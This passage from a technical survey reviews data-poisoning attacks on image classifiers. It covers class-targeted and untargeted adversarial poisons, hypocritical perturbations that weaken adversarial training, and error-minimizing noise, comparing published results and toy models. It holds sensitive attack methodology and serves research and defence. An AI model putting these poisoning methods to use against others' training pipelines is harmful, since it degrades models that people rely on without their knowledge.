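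The class-targeted perturbations identify the label perfectly, as the explanation requires. The untargeted ones identify it almost as well, which is consistent with the near-tie on CIFAR-10 but not with the idea that their features contain little information about the label. In the ten-class illustration, knowing only the wrong class would allow a correct guess just 20% of the time after a collapse and 11% of the time with random targets, so real untargeted perturbations must contain much more information about the label than the wrong class alone provides.

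Part of the extra information probably comes from what the attack removes. The untargeted gradient always contains the term $-\nabla_x z_y$, so PGD weakens the features of the correct class whichever class it moves the image toward. A perturbation that removes dog features therefore marks a picture as a dog, even if the features it adds vary from one dog to the next. A victim could learn to associate weakened dog features with the label "dog" and then misclassify a clean dog, whose features are intact. It is uncertain whether the removal leaves as clear a mark when there are 1,000 classes. Fitting the same linear classifier to ImageNet perturbations would help settle this.

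An experiment by Chen and colleagues came close to the collapse in the illustration. They used their class-targeted method to push the images of nine CIFAR-10 classes toward the tenth, and left the tenth class clean. The trained network assigned every clean test image to the tenth class, so its accuracy was 10%. The network evidently used the shared features to distinguish perturbed images from clean ones, though those features could not have helped it tell the nine classes apart.

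This was an easier case for the poisoner than a real untargeted attack, which perturbs every image. Here one class had no perturbations, so their absence identified it. Still, the experiment shows that a victim model may learn a feature even if it carries little information. A feature worth only a fraction of a bit can do great harm if clean test images all fall on the wrong side of the distinction.

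To do harm, the information must also be in a form that the victim's network picks up easily and that survives augmentation. Yu and colleagues generated artificial patterns that were unrelated to the features of any class but that a linear classifier could separate perfectly. When they built the patterns from small blocks of uniform colour, a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images reached 13.54% accuracy. When they left out the blocks, so that each colour value varied separately, the patterns lost most of their effect on victims who used flips and crops.

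### Stronger features

Class-targeted attacks may also work better because they add stronger features of the wrong class. An untargeted attack can raise the loss by weakening the correct class, without making the picture a convincing example of any other class, whereas a class-targeted attack lowers its loss only by making the target class more probable.

Chen and colleagues tried to strengthen the target's features by moving the numbers that the network computes just before its final classification toward the average for real images of the target class, instead of raising the target's score. At a budget of 2/255, this lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim from 19.92% to 16.91%. For four other architectures, accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 1.3 points.

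Stronger target features therefore seem to help a little. The experiment compared two class-targeted attacks, so it cannot show how much of the advantage over untargeted attacks comes from stronger features. An effect of one to three points is small compared with the gaps on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although those come from other datasets and a larger budget. The contrastive results are also evidence against this explanation, since strong features should mislead a network whether or not it trains with labels.

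### Better transfer

Perturbations that affect many networks might make better poison, because the victim's network differs from the crafting model. Chen and colleagues obtained a large improvement by saving 30 copies of one crafting model at different stages of its training and using all their gradients together. At 2/255, this lowered the victim's accuracy to 19.92%, compared with 41.35% for the ordinary attack, with about the same amount of computation. Thirty separately trained networks did slightly better, at 16.32%, but took 30 times as much computation to train.

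Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of different copies of one network were nearly orthogonal, about as different as those of separate architectures. They had expected the copies to be too similar for this method to work. Because the copies differ, a perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Every poison in this comparison was class-targeted, however, so the results show that transfer can strengthen a class-targeted poison, but not whether a lack of transfer is why untargeted poisons fail.

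Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured transfer directly by recording how often networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 misclassified the poisoned images. They then trained new networks on the same images. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18.

| Poison | Images misclassified by a clean network | Victim's final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted PGD, 10 steps | 14.24% | 61.84% |
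| Class-targeted PGD, 100 steps | 83.90% | 11.59% |
| Class-targeted PGD, 250 steps | 95.55% | 8.15% |
| Recolouring, warping and added noise combined | 100.00% | 80.00% |
| One random pattern per class | 8.35% | 11.64% |

Among the PGD poisons, higher transfer goes with lower accuracy. The 10-step and 100-step poisons both came from ResNet-50 crafting models, so the 50-point difference between them is also fairly direct evidence that the number of steps matters in class-targeted poisoning. Some of the effect may occur because short attacks didn't use the whole perturbation budget, if the steps were small.

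The last two rows do not follow the pattern. The combined attack adds noise, recolours the image and shifts its pixels, and does not keep to the usual budget. It fooled the clean ResNet-18 every time but made a poor poison. The random patterns fooled hardly any network yet were nearly as harmful as 250 steps of PGD. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that stronger and more transferable attacks do not necessarily make stronger poisons.

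The transfer measure counts an image as misclassified whichever wrong class the network predicts. For a class-targeted poison, it would be more useful to measure how often other networks predict the intended class, because the victim is supposed to link that class's features to the wrong label. An attack can fool every network without adding any consistent feature, and the recolouring attack may be an example. Transfer of the intended class could therefore still matter a great deal, even though transfer of errors in general is a poor guide to how well a poison works.

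### Consistency within a class

A fixed target makes the perturbations within a class more alike, which may help the victim's network learn them. Tao and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by giving all images of a class the same perturbation, computed to push the whole class toward its target. A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 9.40%, compared with 15.70% when each image had its own class-targeted perturbation. The crafting model and the perturbation budget were the same, so a repeated pattern seems to be more harmful than one adapted to each image.

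Perturbations computed separately for each image share some of this regularity. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* compares the noise from several poisons and finds it much more similar within a class than between classes, even when the poisoner computes it image by image.

Wang and colleagues' strongly augmented class-targeted poison provides further evidence. In their plots of the CIFAR-10 perturbations, the classes are less clearly separated than in the ordinary class-targeted poison. Against ordinary training, the two poisons work equally well on CIFAR-10, but the augmented one is weaker on every dataset with more classes. It leaves the victim model with 7.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.2% for the ordinary poison, and 29.8% compared with 11.5% on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes and larger images. The augmentation changed other things too, so poorer separation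 is only a likely cause.

Consistency is part of the attack-matrix explanation. In the illustration, it corresponds to low $H(W\mid Y)$, whereas a collapse into a few classes lowers $H(W)$. An untargeted attack could be inconsistent, collapse into a few classes, or both, and the victim's accuracy does not show which. If consistency alone were enough, pushing all classes toward the same target would work as well as a permutation.

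### Random targets and the choice of permutation

Random targets would help separate these explanations. Suppose a poisoner chose a wrong class at random for each image, ran the class-targeted attack and kept the correct labels. The target features would be as strong as with a permutation, and the perturbations should transfer about as well, but the wrong class would barely predict the label. If the victim still did well on clean images, fixed targets would have to work mainly because they predict the label. No published experiment appears to make this comparison.

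Li and colleagues also vary the wrong class in their attack on pretrained networks, but for a different purpose. While strengthening each class's noise pattern, they start with the wrong class that the network scores highest for a picture, then use random wrong classes, and finish with the one it scores lowest. The wrong class varies only while the poisoner is making the noise. In the finished training set, each class has its own pattern and its correct label, so the link between noise and label stays intact.

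Researchers have paid little attention to the choice of permutation. In the illustration, every permutation carries the same information, so the poisoner's choice should not matter. But if the strength of the added features mattered most, similar and dissimilar target classes might give quite different results, since a small perturbation can presumably turn a cat into a dog more easily than into a ship.

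Different groups have used permutations that vary a good deal in how many classes get a target of the same broad kind, animal or vehicle. Wang and colleagues move each label one place down the CIFAR-10 list, which gives eight of the ten classes a target of the same kind. Fowl and colleagues move it three places, which reduces the number to four. Chen and colleagues move it five places, which pairs cats with ships and deer with trucks and leaves only birds and horses with a target of the same kind.

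All three permutations produce strong poisons at 8/255. Victims' accuracy falls to 9.2% with Wang and colleagues' augmented version, 7.25% with Fowl and colleagues' and 4.73% with Chen and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues' full method also uses saved copies of the crafting model and the averages of the target classes. These differences in method prevent a fair ranking of the permutations, but the results show that a poison can be strong at this budget even with dissimilar targets. Chen and colleagues' method also reduced accuracy to 14.68% at 2/255 with the same mostly dissimilar pairs, although the smaller budget leaves less room to add the features of a ship to a cat.

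## Hypocritical perturbations: lowering a fixed model's error

A class-targeted poison pushes each class toward a different one. If the poisoner instead makes each class its own target, PGD lowers the crafting model's loss on the correct label and produces a hypocritical perturbation. The crafting model classifies the perturbed images more confidently than the originals, but a victim model trained on them does worse on clean images. A hypocritical poison usually reduces accuracy less than an adversarial poison does. It reduces accuracy more than an adversarial poison when the victim uses adversarial training, which means training on perturbations recomputed at each step so that the model resists small changes to its input.

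### False friends at test time

The idea comes from *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020), which studies test images. It defines a hypocritical example as an image that a model would misclassify, but that someone has changed slightly so that the model classifies it correctly. This is the opposite of an adversarial example. Whoever makes the change is a "false friend" because it hides the model's mistakes.

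Hiding a model's mistakes is dangerous when someone is deciding whether to use it. Self-driving cars, for example, may have to pass a test on designated roads. Tao and colleagues imagine an attacker, disguised as a road cleaner, who subtly alters the signs along the route. A car with a poor vision system would pass the test and then misread ordinary signs elsewhere.

They measure the danger by the share of images that a false friend could make the model classify correctly, which they call the hypocritical risk:

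$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{hyp}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathbb{1}\big(F(x';\theta)=y\big)\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 8/255, the risk was close to 100% for nearly every trained network tested on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on images with random labels had 9.8% accuracy on clean test images and 100% on hypocritically perturbed ones. Even without training, a simple fully connected network with random parameters went from 8.56% to 99.56%, although an untrained VGG-16 reached only 57.25%.

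Hypocritical perturbations could hide an availability attack, which a victim would normally notice by testing the model on clean images. One poisoned VGG-16 correctly classified 12.19% of clean images but 99.49% of hypocritical ones, so an attacker who also controlled the test images could make the model look almost perfect. That attacker would need more access than a poisoner usually has, because the experiments computed the perturbations from the tested network itself.

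### Reversing the gradient step

In 2021, Tao and colleagues added hypocritical perturbations to training images. Each PGD step lowers the loss on the correct label $y$, whereas an untargeted poison raises it. A class-targeted poison also lowers the loss, but for the wrong class $g(y)$. A poisoner can therefore switch between hypocritical and class-targeted perturbations by changing one argument in the code, and both take the same time to make.

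The crafting model already classifies most of its training images correctly, so there is little loss left to remove. If it gives a picture of a cat a 99% probability of being a cat, the loss is about 0.01, and raising the probability to 99.9999% lowers the loss to 0.000001. Every colour value still moves by a full step, because the sign function discards the size of the gradient. After 100 steps, a hypocritical perturbation can be as large as an adversarial one.

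### Why help can harm

An ordinary photo of a cat contains some non-robust cat features. Hypocritical perturbations make these features much stronger in every cat picture in the training set. The victim model can then fit the data by relying heavily on these features and less on the visible cat. In clean test images, the features have only their usual strength, which may be too weak to identify the class.

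As an invented example, suppose a network computes a score from non-robust features, and the score averages +1 for clean cats and −1 for clean dogs, with a standard deviation of 2 in each class. The poison moves the averages to +5 and −5. A classifier using only the score's sign would correctly classify 99.4% of the poisoned images but only 69% of the clean ones.

The features still belong to the right class, so the victim connects cat features with "cat" but gives them too much weight. It should make more mistakes than usual, but there is no particular reason to expect it to score below 10% on CIFAR-10, as there is with an adversarial poison.

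### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 victims that Tao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The same network reached 94.62% when trained on clean data.

| Perturbation | Separate for each image | Shared by all images in a class |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 15.70% | 9.40% |
| Hypocritical | 61.35% | 13.58% |
| Random | Not tested | 10.12% |

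When each image has its own perturbation, the hypocritical poison lowers accuracy by 33 points and the class-targeted poison lowers it by 79. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a gap of more than 45 points is too large to be due to chance.

For the shared version, the poisoner computes one pattern $\xi_y$ for each class by solving

$$\min_{\|\xi_y\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} L(F(x_i+\xi_y;\theta^*),\,y).$$

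This pattern is far more harmful than separate hypocritical perturbations, even though it isn't tailored to individual images. Repetition probably matters more than the pattern's features, because a shared random pattern, which contains no features of any class, does slightly more damage. Tao and colleagues connect these results to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn a few easy patterns and neglect other useful ones.

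The separate perturbations are therefore better evidence about the effect of strengthening real features. They show that this does harm, but much less than adding a wrong class's features.

### A model with two Gaussian classes

Tao and colleagues also compare the two directions in a model simple enough to solve exactly. There are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each "image" is a list of $d+1$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution:

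$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \mu=(1,\eta,\dots,\eta).$$

The first number is a strong feature, with an average of $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. The remaining $d$ numbers are weak features, with averages of only $+\eta$ and $-\eta$. All have independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A single weak feature gives almost no information about the class, but thousands of them together can give a lot.

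The poisoner changes each weak feature by $2\eta$ and leaves the strong feature unchanged. Adversarial perturbations move the averages of the weak features from $\eta$ to $-\eta$, so that they indicate the wrong class. Hypocritical perturbations move them from $\eta$ to $3\eta$.

Suppose that the victim trains on data with class averages $+m$ and $-m$. The best possible classifier multiplies each feature by its average in $m$, adds up the results and takes the sign, which gives $\mathrm{sgn}(m^\top x)$. On clean data, $y\,m^\top x$ has mean $m^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|m\|$. The answer is correct when this quantity is positive, so the clean accuracy is

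$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m^\top\mu}{\sigma\|m\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Writing $s=d\eta^2$, the three kinds of training data give

$$\text{clean: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{1+s}}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \text{adversarial: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-s}{\sigma\sqrt{1+s}}\right),\qquad \text{hypocritical: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+3s}{\sigma\sqrt{1+9s}}\right).$$

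The table uses $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.01$.

| Weak features | $s$ | Clean training | Adversarial | Hypocritical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 92% | 50% | 90% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 98% | 16% | 97% |

After adversarial poisoning, the victim gives the weak features negative weights, so on clean data they count against the correct class. With 10,000 weak features, their combined effect exactly cancels that of the strong feature, and the victim does no better than guessing. With 30,000, they outweigh the strong feature, and the victim is usually wrong.

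After hypocritical poisoning, the weak features have three times as much weight relative to the strong one as they should. They still point to the right class, so the only harm is extra noise in the sum. Accuracy is lowest with about 1,100 weak features, at 82.7%, slightly below the 84.1% from the strong feature alone. Adding more weak features helps the victim because their noise averages out. Tao and colleagues prove that the adversarial direction is always worse for the victim than the hypocritical one, and that both are worse than clean data.

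### Where the toy model departs from the experiments

The model predicts the order correctly but greatly underestimates the harm from hypocritical perturbations. According to the formulas, a hypocritical shift of $2\eta$ lowers accuracy by at most about 3.5 points, whatever the noise level or number of features. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 33 points.

The budget may be one reason. Tao and colleagues chose $2\eta$ for mathematical convenience, but 8/255 may be much larger relative to the natural strength of non-robust features. In the model with 1,000 weak features, a budget of 0.2 instead of 0.02 raises their average from 0.01 to 0.21. The victim then gives each one 21 times its proper weight, and its clean accuracy falls from 85% to 68%. With the same budget in the adversarial direction, clean accuracy falls to 44%. These figures look closer to the experimental results, although nobody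 has measured which value of $\eta$ describes real images.

Separate and shared perturbations are also the same in the model, because its crafting model is a linear classifier. The gradient points in the same direction for every image of a class, so perturbing images one at a time gives them all the same shift. On CIFAR-10, however, the shared pattern did far more damage than separate perturbations. The victim in the model is an ideal classifier that weighs every feature by its usefulness. It has no simplicity bias, so it cannot neglect the strong feature just because another pattern is easier to learn.

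### A victim who uses adversarial training

So far, the victim has wanted only high accuracy on ordinary images. Some victims also want a model that resists adversarial examples at test time. The usual method is adversarial training, in which PGD perturbs each training image to raise the current model's loss and the model then learns from the perturbed version. The defence budget is the largest perturbation PGD may use during this training. Adversarial training also restores much of the clean accuracy that availability poisons take away.

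Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, asked whether a poison could make the resulting model less robust. Their "stability attack" aims to lower robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has perturbed them. Such an attack is pointless against ordinary training, because a ResNet-18 trained that way on clean CIFAR-10 scores 94.23% on clean images but already scores 0% after 20 steps of PGD.

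The poison, the defence and the test-time attack each had a budget of 8/255. The table gives averages over three runs with a ResNet-18. AutoAttack combines several attacks, and researchers consider it more reliable than PGD alone.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.17% | 50.63% | 46.99% |
| DeepConfuse | 81.25% | 48.25% | 44.79% |
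| Adversarial poison | 77.35% | 49.95% | 46.13% |
| Hypocritical poison | 88.07% | 37.61% | 35.44% |

The adversarial poison lowers accuracy under PGD by less than one point, while the hypocritical poison lowers it by 13 points. With ordinary training, the adversarial poison is the more harmful of the two, leaving clean accuracy at 8.60%, compared with 75.92% for the hypocritical poison.

The hypocritical poison also raises clean accuracy by almost six points. This fits the idea of a false friend, since someone who checked only clean accuracy would conclude that the training data was unusually good. The victim sees the damage only after testing the finished model with adversarial attacks.

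### Why the order reverses

Tao and colleagues explain the reversal with a similar Gaussian model. This time the poisoner changes all the features, including the strong one, by $\epsilon$. The victim trains a linear classifier adversarially with the same budget.

Against a linear classifier, the training-time attack shifts each feature with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ against the correct label, and each feature with a negative weight by $\epsilon$ the other way. A feature whose average is smaller than $\epsilon$ in size can't help whether its weight is positive or negative, so its best weight is zero. A feature with a larger average remains useful, but its average is effectively smaller by $\epsilon$.

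The table applies this rule with $\eta=0.01$ and a budget of $\epsilon=0.02$, and gives the feature averages for class $+1$ before and after the training-time attack.

| Training data | Strong feature, before | Strong feature, after | Weak feature, before | Weak feature, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Adversarial poison | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Hypocritical poison | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

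Adversarial training on clean data removes the weak features and leaves a robust classifier that uses only the strong one. Training on the adversarial poison has the same result, because a weak feature with an average of −0.01 is as easy to remove as one with an average of +0.01. Tao and colleagues prove this for any budget from $\eta/2$ up to $1/2$.

Against the hypocritical poison, the defence uses its whole budget cancelling the poisoner's changes exactly. This leaves the averages of the clean data, 1.00 and 0.01, so the victim gets the classifier that ordinary training on clean data would have produced. That classifier depends on the weak features and has no special resistance to attack.

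Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\sigma=1$. The robust classifier scores about 84% both on clean data and under attack. The ordinary classifier scores 92% on clean data and at most 50% under attack. With 30,000 weak features, the ordinary classifier's scores become 98% and at most 16%. Replacing the robust classifier with the ordinary one therefore raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, as happened on CIFAR-10.

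However, real adversarial poisons sometimes do harm. On the SVHN house numbers, one lowered accuracy under PGD from 57.15% to 46.71%, though the hypocritical poison lowered it further, to 38.17%. The theorem doesn't rule out such harm because it covers only linear classifiers and a shift of the same size in every feature.

The order was the same on two harder datasets. CIFAR-100 victims fell from 28.38% to 26.19% with adversarial perturbations and 21.51% with hypocritical ones. Victims trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 22.99% to 20.01% and 15.61%, respectively. In all three comparisons, Tao and colleagues made both poisons with the same crafting model, so the difference comes from the direction of the perturbation.

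### Slightly robust crafting models

The crafting model for these stability attacks is slightly robust. Tao and colleagues trained it adversarially for ten passes through the data with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the poison's budget. They made the perturbations by running 100 steps of PGD on this model. Of the crafting budgets they tried, 2/255 reduced the victim's robustness the most.

This choice comes from the Gaussian model. Its ordinary classifier resists changes smaller than $\eta$ because the weak features still point the right way after them. An ordinary deep network, however, may rely on patterns that even smaller changes can reverse. Training the crafting model with a small budget removes the most fragile patterns and leaves those of moderate strength for the poisoner to reinforce. A very robust crafting model would probably be a poor choice because it would mostly strengthen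 features that withstand the test-time attack.

Fowl and colleagues had also tried an adversarially trained crafting model, and their poison failed. Tao and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to Fowl and colleagues' use of adversarial perturbations. But Fowl and colleagues were trying to reduce the clean accuracy of ordinary victims, and the slightly robust hypocritical poison is not very good at that either, since it leaves them with 75.92% accuracy. The two results do not conflict, because a poisoner needs different perturbations to harm clean accuracy than to harm robustness.

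The attack works on architectures other than the ResNet-18 used to make it. Across five other networks, it lowered accuracy under PGD by 12 to 14 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for adversarial perturbations from the same crafting model. The accuracy of a WideResNet, the most robust of the five, fell from 53.91% to 41.07%.

Tao and colleagues also compared the hypocritical poison with error-minimizing noise designed to withstand adversarial training. For this test, they strengthened their own method by randomly transforming the images during crafting. The two attacks were about equally strong, with accuracy under PGD at 34.89% for the hypocritical poison and 35.40% for the error-minimizing noise. The hypocritical poison took 36 minutes to make, while the error-minimizing noise took more than 22 hours, mostly because its crafting model is slow to train.

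### A larger defence budget

In the Gaussian model, a slightly larger defence budget is enough to stop the attack. The hypocritical poison raises the average of each weak feature to $\epsilon+\eta$, so a defence budget of $\epsilon+\eta$ reduces that average to zero. Tao and colleagues prove that any smaller budget produces a classifier that still uses all the weak features.

Nobody knows $\eta$ for real data, but a budget of $2\epsilon$ is enough for any poison limited to $\epsilon$. The poisoned training image is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, and a test-time attack of size $\epsilon$ adds at most another $\epsilon$, so any attacked version of the original is within $2\epsilon$ of the poisoned image. A model that classifies everything within that distance correctly therefore also resists attacks on the original. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a model,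 and larger budgets make it harder to find.

With a poison budget of 8/255, the useful range for the defence is therefore between 8/255 and 16/255. Tao and colleagues got the best result for standard adversarial training at 14/255.

| Defence against the hypocritical poison | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 8/255 | 88.07% | 37.61% |
| Budget 8/255, with blurred training images | 83.95% | 42.80% |
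| Budget 14/255 | 80.00% | 52.92% |

The larger budget brings accuracy under PGD slightly above the 50.63% that the victim would get by training on clean data with a budget of 8/255. It also lowers clean accuracy by eight points compared with the weaker defence. Two variants of adversarial training gave similar results, with 51.77% at a budget of 12/255 and 53.82% at 14/255.

The victim has to choose the budget without knowing the poisoner's. Trying several budgets is slow because each requires a new adversarial training run. The victim would also need clean test images to compare the results, and might have no reason to suspect poisoning if clean accuracy looked good.

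Clean training data also limits the damage. When 40% of the training images were clean and the rest carried hypocritical poison, the model had 46.98% accuracy under PGD. With 10% clean, it had 41.51%, compared with 30.65% for a model trained on the clean 10% alone. The poisoned images added almost 11 points of robustness. A data owner who hoped to make them worthless to a scraper would have failed, even though the model was less robust than one trained entirely on clean data.

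### Tests since 2024

Later work suggests that the relative size of the poison and defence budgets matters for other attacks too. In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) tested several poisons on CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 8/255 and a defence budget of only 4/255. They list hypocritical perturbations and ordinary error-minimizing noise among the effective attacks on robustness. When Tao and colleagues tested ordinary error-minimizing noise against a defence budget of 8/255, it did no harm, and accuracy under PGD was 50.74%.

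Wang, Liu and Gao also measured the gap between a model's robust accuracy on its training images and on new images poisoned in the same way. Adversarial training usually produces a large gap because models overfit. Effective poisons made the gap smaller. On CIFAR-100, larger hypocritical perturbations reduced both the gap and robust test accuracy. A victim who tested on held-out poisoned data could therefore see unusually little overfitting and take it for a good sign.

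*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) has a similar goal against victims who use ordinary training. The trained model is meant to have normal clean accuracy but fail when images contain noise, fog or small adversarial changes. The method alternates between training a network on clean and perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations. Each adjustment lowers the loss on the perturbed images while increasing its curvature, so that the loss rises steeply when an image changes a little. These are not hypocritical perturbations in the strict sense, because the network trains alongside them.

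In one demonstration, He et al. added 1,000 different samples of random noise to the same image. A clean model's loss mostly changed by less than 2, while a poisoned model's changed by up to 8. Sensitivity to natural noise is the more important part of this threat, because an ordinarily trained network already has almost no resistance to adversarial changes of 8/255.

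## Adversarial poisons compared with error-minimizing noise

Error-minimizing noise and hypocritical perturbations are both designed to lower a model's loss on the correct label, but with error-minimizing noise the model is trained along with the noise instead of beforehand. This makes the noise far more harmful than hypocritical perturbations to a victim who uses standard training, though usually less harmful than an adversarial poison.

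### Training the model and the noise together

Huang and colleagues generate error-minimizing noise by alternating between two stages. First, the crafting model, a ResNet-18, takes ten training steps on the perturbed images. The poisoner then freezes the model and runs 20 steps of PGD on every training image, moving each colour value by 0.8/255 per step in the direction that lowers the loss on the correct label. The stages repeat until the model misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. A new ResNet-18 trained on the final perturbed CIFAR-10 images reached 19.93% clean accuracy, compared with 94.77% for one trained on clean data.

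The poisoner is solving

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i).$$

A hypocritical perturbation minimizes the same sum over the noise alone, with the parameters fixed at $\theta^*$. In 2022, Tao and colleagues found that victims reached 22.72% accuracy with error-minimizing noise and 75.92% with hypocritical perturbations. That comparison is a little unfair because they made the hypocritical perturbations with a slightly robust crafting model. Their 2021 version, made with an ordinary crafting model, left victims with 61.35% accuracy, so joint training seems to account for about 40 points of the gap.

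A linear crafting model illustrates how the two stages can reinforce each other. Suppose that it gives class $k$ the score $w_k\cdot x$ and the probability $p_k$. For an image of class $y$, a PGD step changes the noise, before clipping, by

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(w_y-\sum_k p_k w_k\Big),$$

and a training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights for the correct class by

$$\eta\,(1-p_y)\,(x+\delta).$$

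The PGD step adds to the image whatever the weights for its class already respond to, and the training step then adds that noise to the weights. All images of a class share the same weights, so their noise drifts toward a common pattern. If the model starts from random parameters, as Yu and colleagues describe, the pattern doesn't have to resemble anything in real images of the class. Hypocritical perturbations use only the PGD step, so they can strengthen only features that the finished model learned from real images. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so the noise will be less uniform than in this example.

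Huang and colleagues instead argue that error-minimizing noise works because a network learns little from examples whose loss is already near zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because a low loss on the model used to craft a poison is neither necessary nor sufficient for the poison to be strong. Hypocritical perturbations also bring that loss close to zero but do much less harm, while adversarial poisons raise it and do more harm.

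### Head-to-head results

Scores from separate papers are hard to compare because laboratories train their victim models differently. *APBench* (2023), a benchmark for availability attacks and defences, tries to solve this by standardizing the perturbations and training settings across methods. Four papers compare the two kinds of poison within one set of experiments. One of them, *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), also proposes an explanation for these attacks. The table gives the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10, in percent.

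| Source | Clean data | Error-minimizing | Adversarial | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | 94.56 | 19.85 | 6.25 | Untargeted, 250 steps |
| Tao and colleagues | 94.23 | 22.72 | 8.60 | Fowl and colleagues' method |
| Zhu and colleagues | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 | Fowl and colleagues' method |
| Liu and colleagues | 91.45 | 24.82 | 19.11 | Class-targeted, original code |

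The adversarial poison does more damage in all four comparisons, by 13 or 14 points in three and by about six in the test by Liu and colleagues. The untargeted 6.25% comes from a favourable set of starting perturbations, but Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison reduced the same kind of victim to 7.25% accuracy, so the favourable start doesn't explain the difference. Yu and colleagues list 19.93% and 6.25%, which match the originally published figures to the second decimal and so may not be independent measurements.

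The adversarial poison's advantage in the table may depend partly on the victim's data augmentation. When Liu and colleagues left out random flips and crops, error-minimizing noise reduced accuracy to 21.43%, while the class-targeted adversarial poison reduced it only to 35.90%.

With more classes, the comparison depends on whether the adversarial poison is class-targeted or untargeted. Huang and colleagues' error-minimizing noise left a ResNet-18 with 14.81% accuracy on CIFAR-100. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a class-targeted poison left 3.2% and an untargeted one 42.7%. These figures come from different laboratories, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that error-minimizing noise falls between the two in strength. It avoids the untargeted attack's difficulty with many classes because the poisoner lowers the loss on the correct label and never has to choose a wrong class.

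Clean data removes most of the difference. Yu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of poisoned images.

| Share poisoned | Clean images only | With error-minimizing images | With adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.7% |

A scraper gains at most about three points from adding either kind of poisoned image to the clean ones. The two poisons are therefore about equally effective for a data owner who expects the scraper to have clean images from elsewhere.

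The difference in computing time is harder to settle. In Liu and colleagues' timings, the class-targeted poison took about 24 times as long to make as error-minimizing noise. Yu and colleagues measured roughly 4,100 seconds for adversarial examples and 3,500 for error-minimizing noise, both on one GPU. The two groups used different hardware and may have used different settings, and the number of restarts alone could change the adversarial poison's time severalfold.

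### Why Huang and colleagues found adversarial noise weak

Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about which kind of noise is stronger. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image separately with an ordinary 20-step PGD attack that raised the loss, and reported that a network trained on these images still learned well. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated the claim that 20-step adversarial examples fail as poison, but they cite Huang and colleagues for it, so this is not independent evidence.

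The number of steps is the most obvious remaining difference that might explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues, like Fowl and colleagues, used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the crafting model, so its architecture can't be the cause. The choice of direction alone can't explain the disagreement either, because Fowl and colleagues' strongest results were also untargeted.

Twenty steps may be too few to use the budget well, as ten probably were in Nakkiran's attack. If Huang and colleagues used the same step size as for their error-minimizing noise, a colour value needed all 20 steps to move from one end of the range the budget allows to the other.

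Even so, a 20-step poison should do substantial damage, because ten class-targeted steps left Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' victim model with 61.84% accuracy and 50 untargeted steps left Fowl and colleagues' model with 16.53%. Other differences probably weakened Huang and colleagues' attack further. Fowl and colleagues had selected a good set of starting perturbations, and being untargeted seems to hurt a weak attack more, as it did with Wang and colleagues' augmented poisons.

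Huang and colleagues' own experiments suggested that error-maximizing noise could work. When every image in a class shared one error-maximizing pattern, the victim's clean accuracy never rose above 50% and fell further later in training. Their negative result is best read as evidence about short, untargeted attacks computed separately for each image, not as evidence that raising the loss is the wrong approach.

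### Noise that a linear classifier can read

Perturbations that raise the loss and perturbations that lower it can both ruin training. Yu and colleagues propose that both kinds act as shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if most training photographs of cows have grass in the background, a network may rely on the grass and fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

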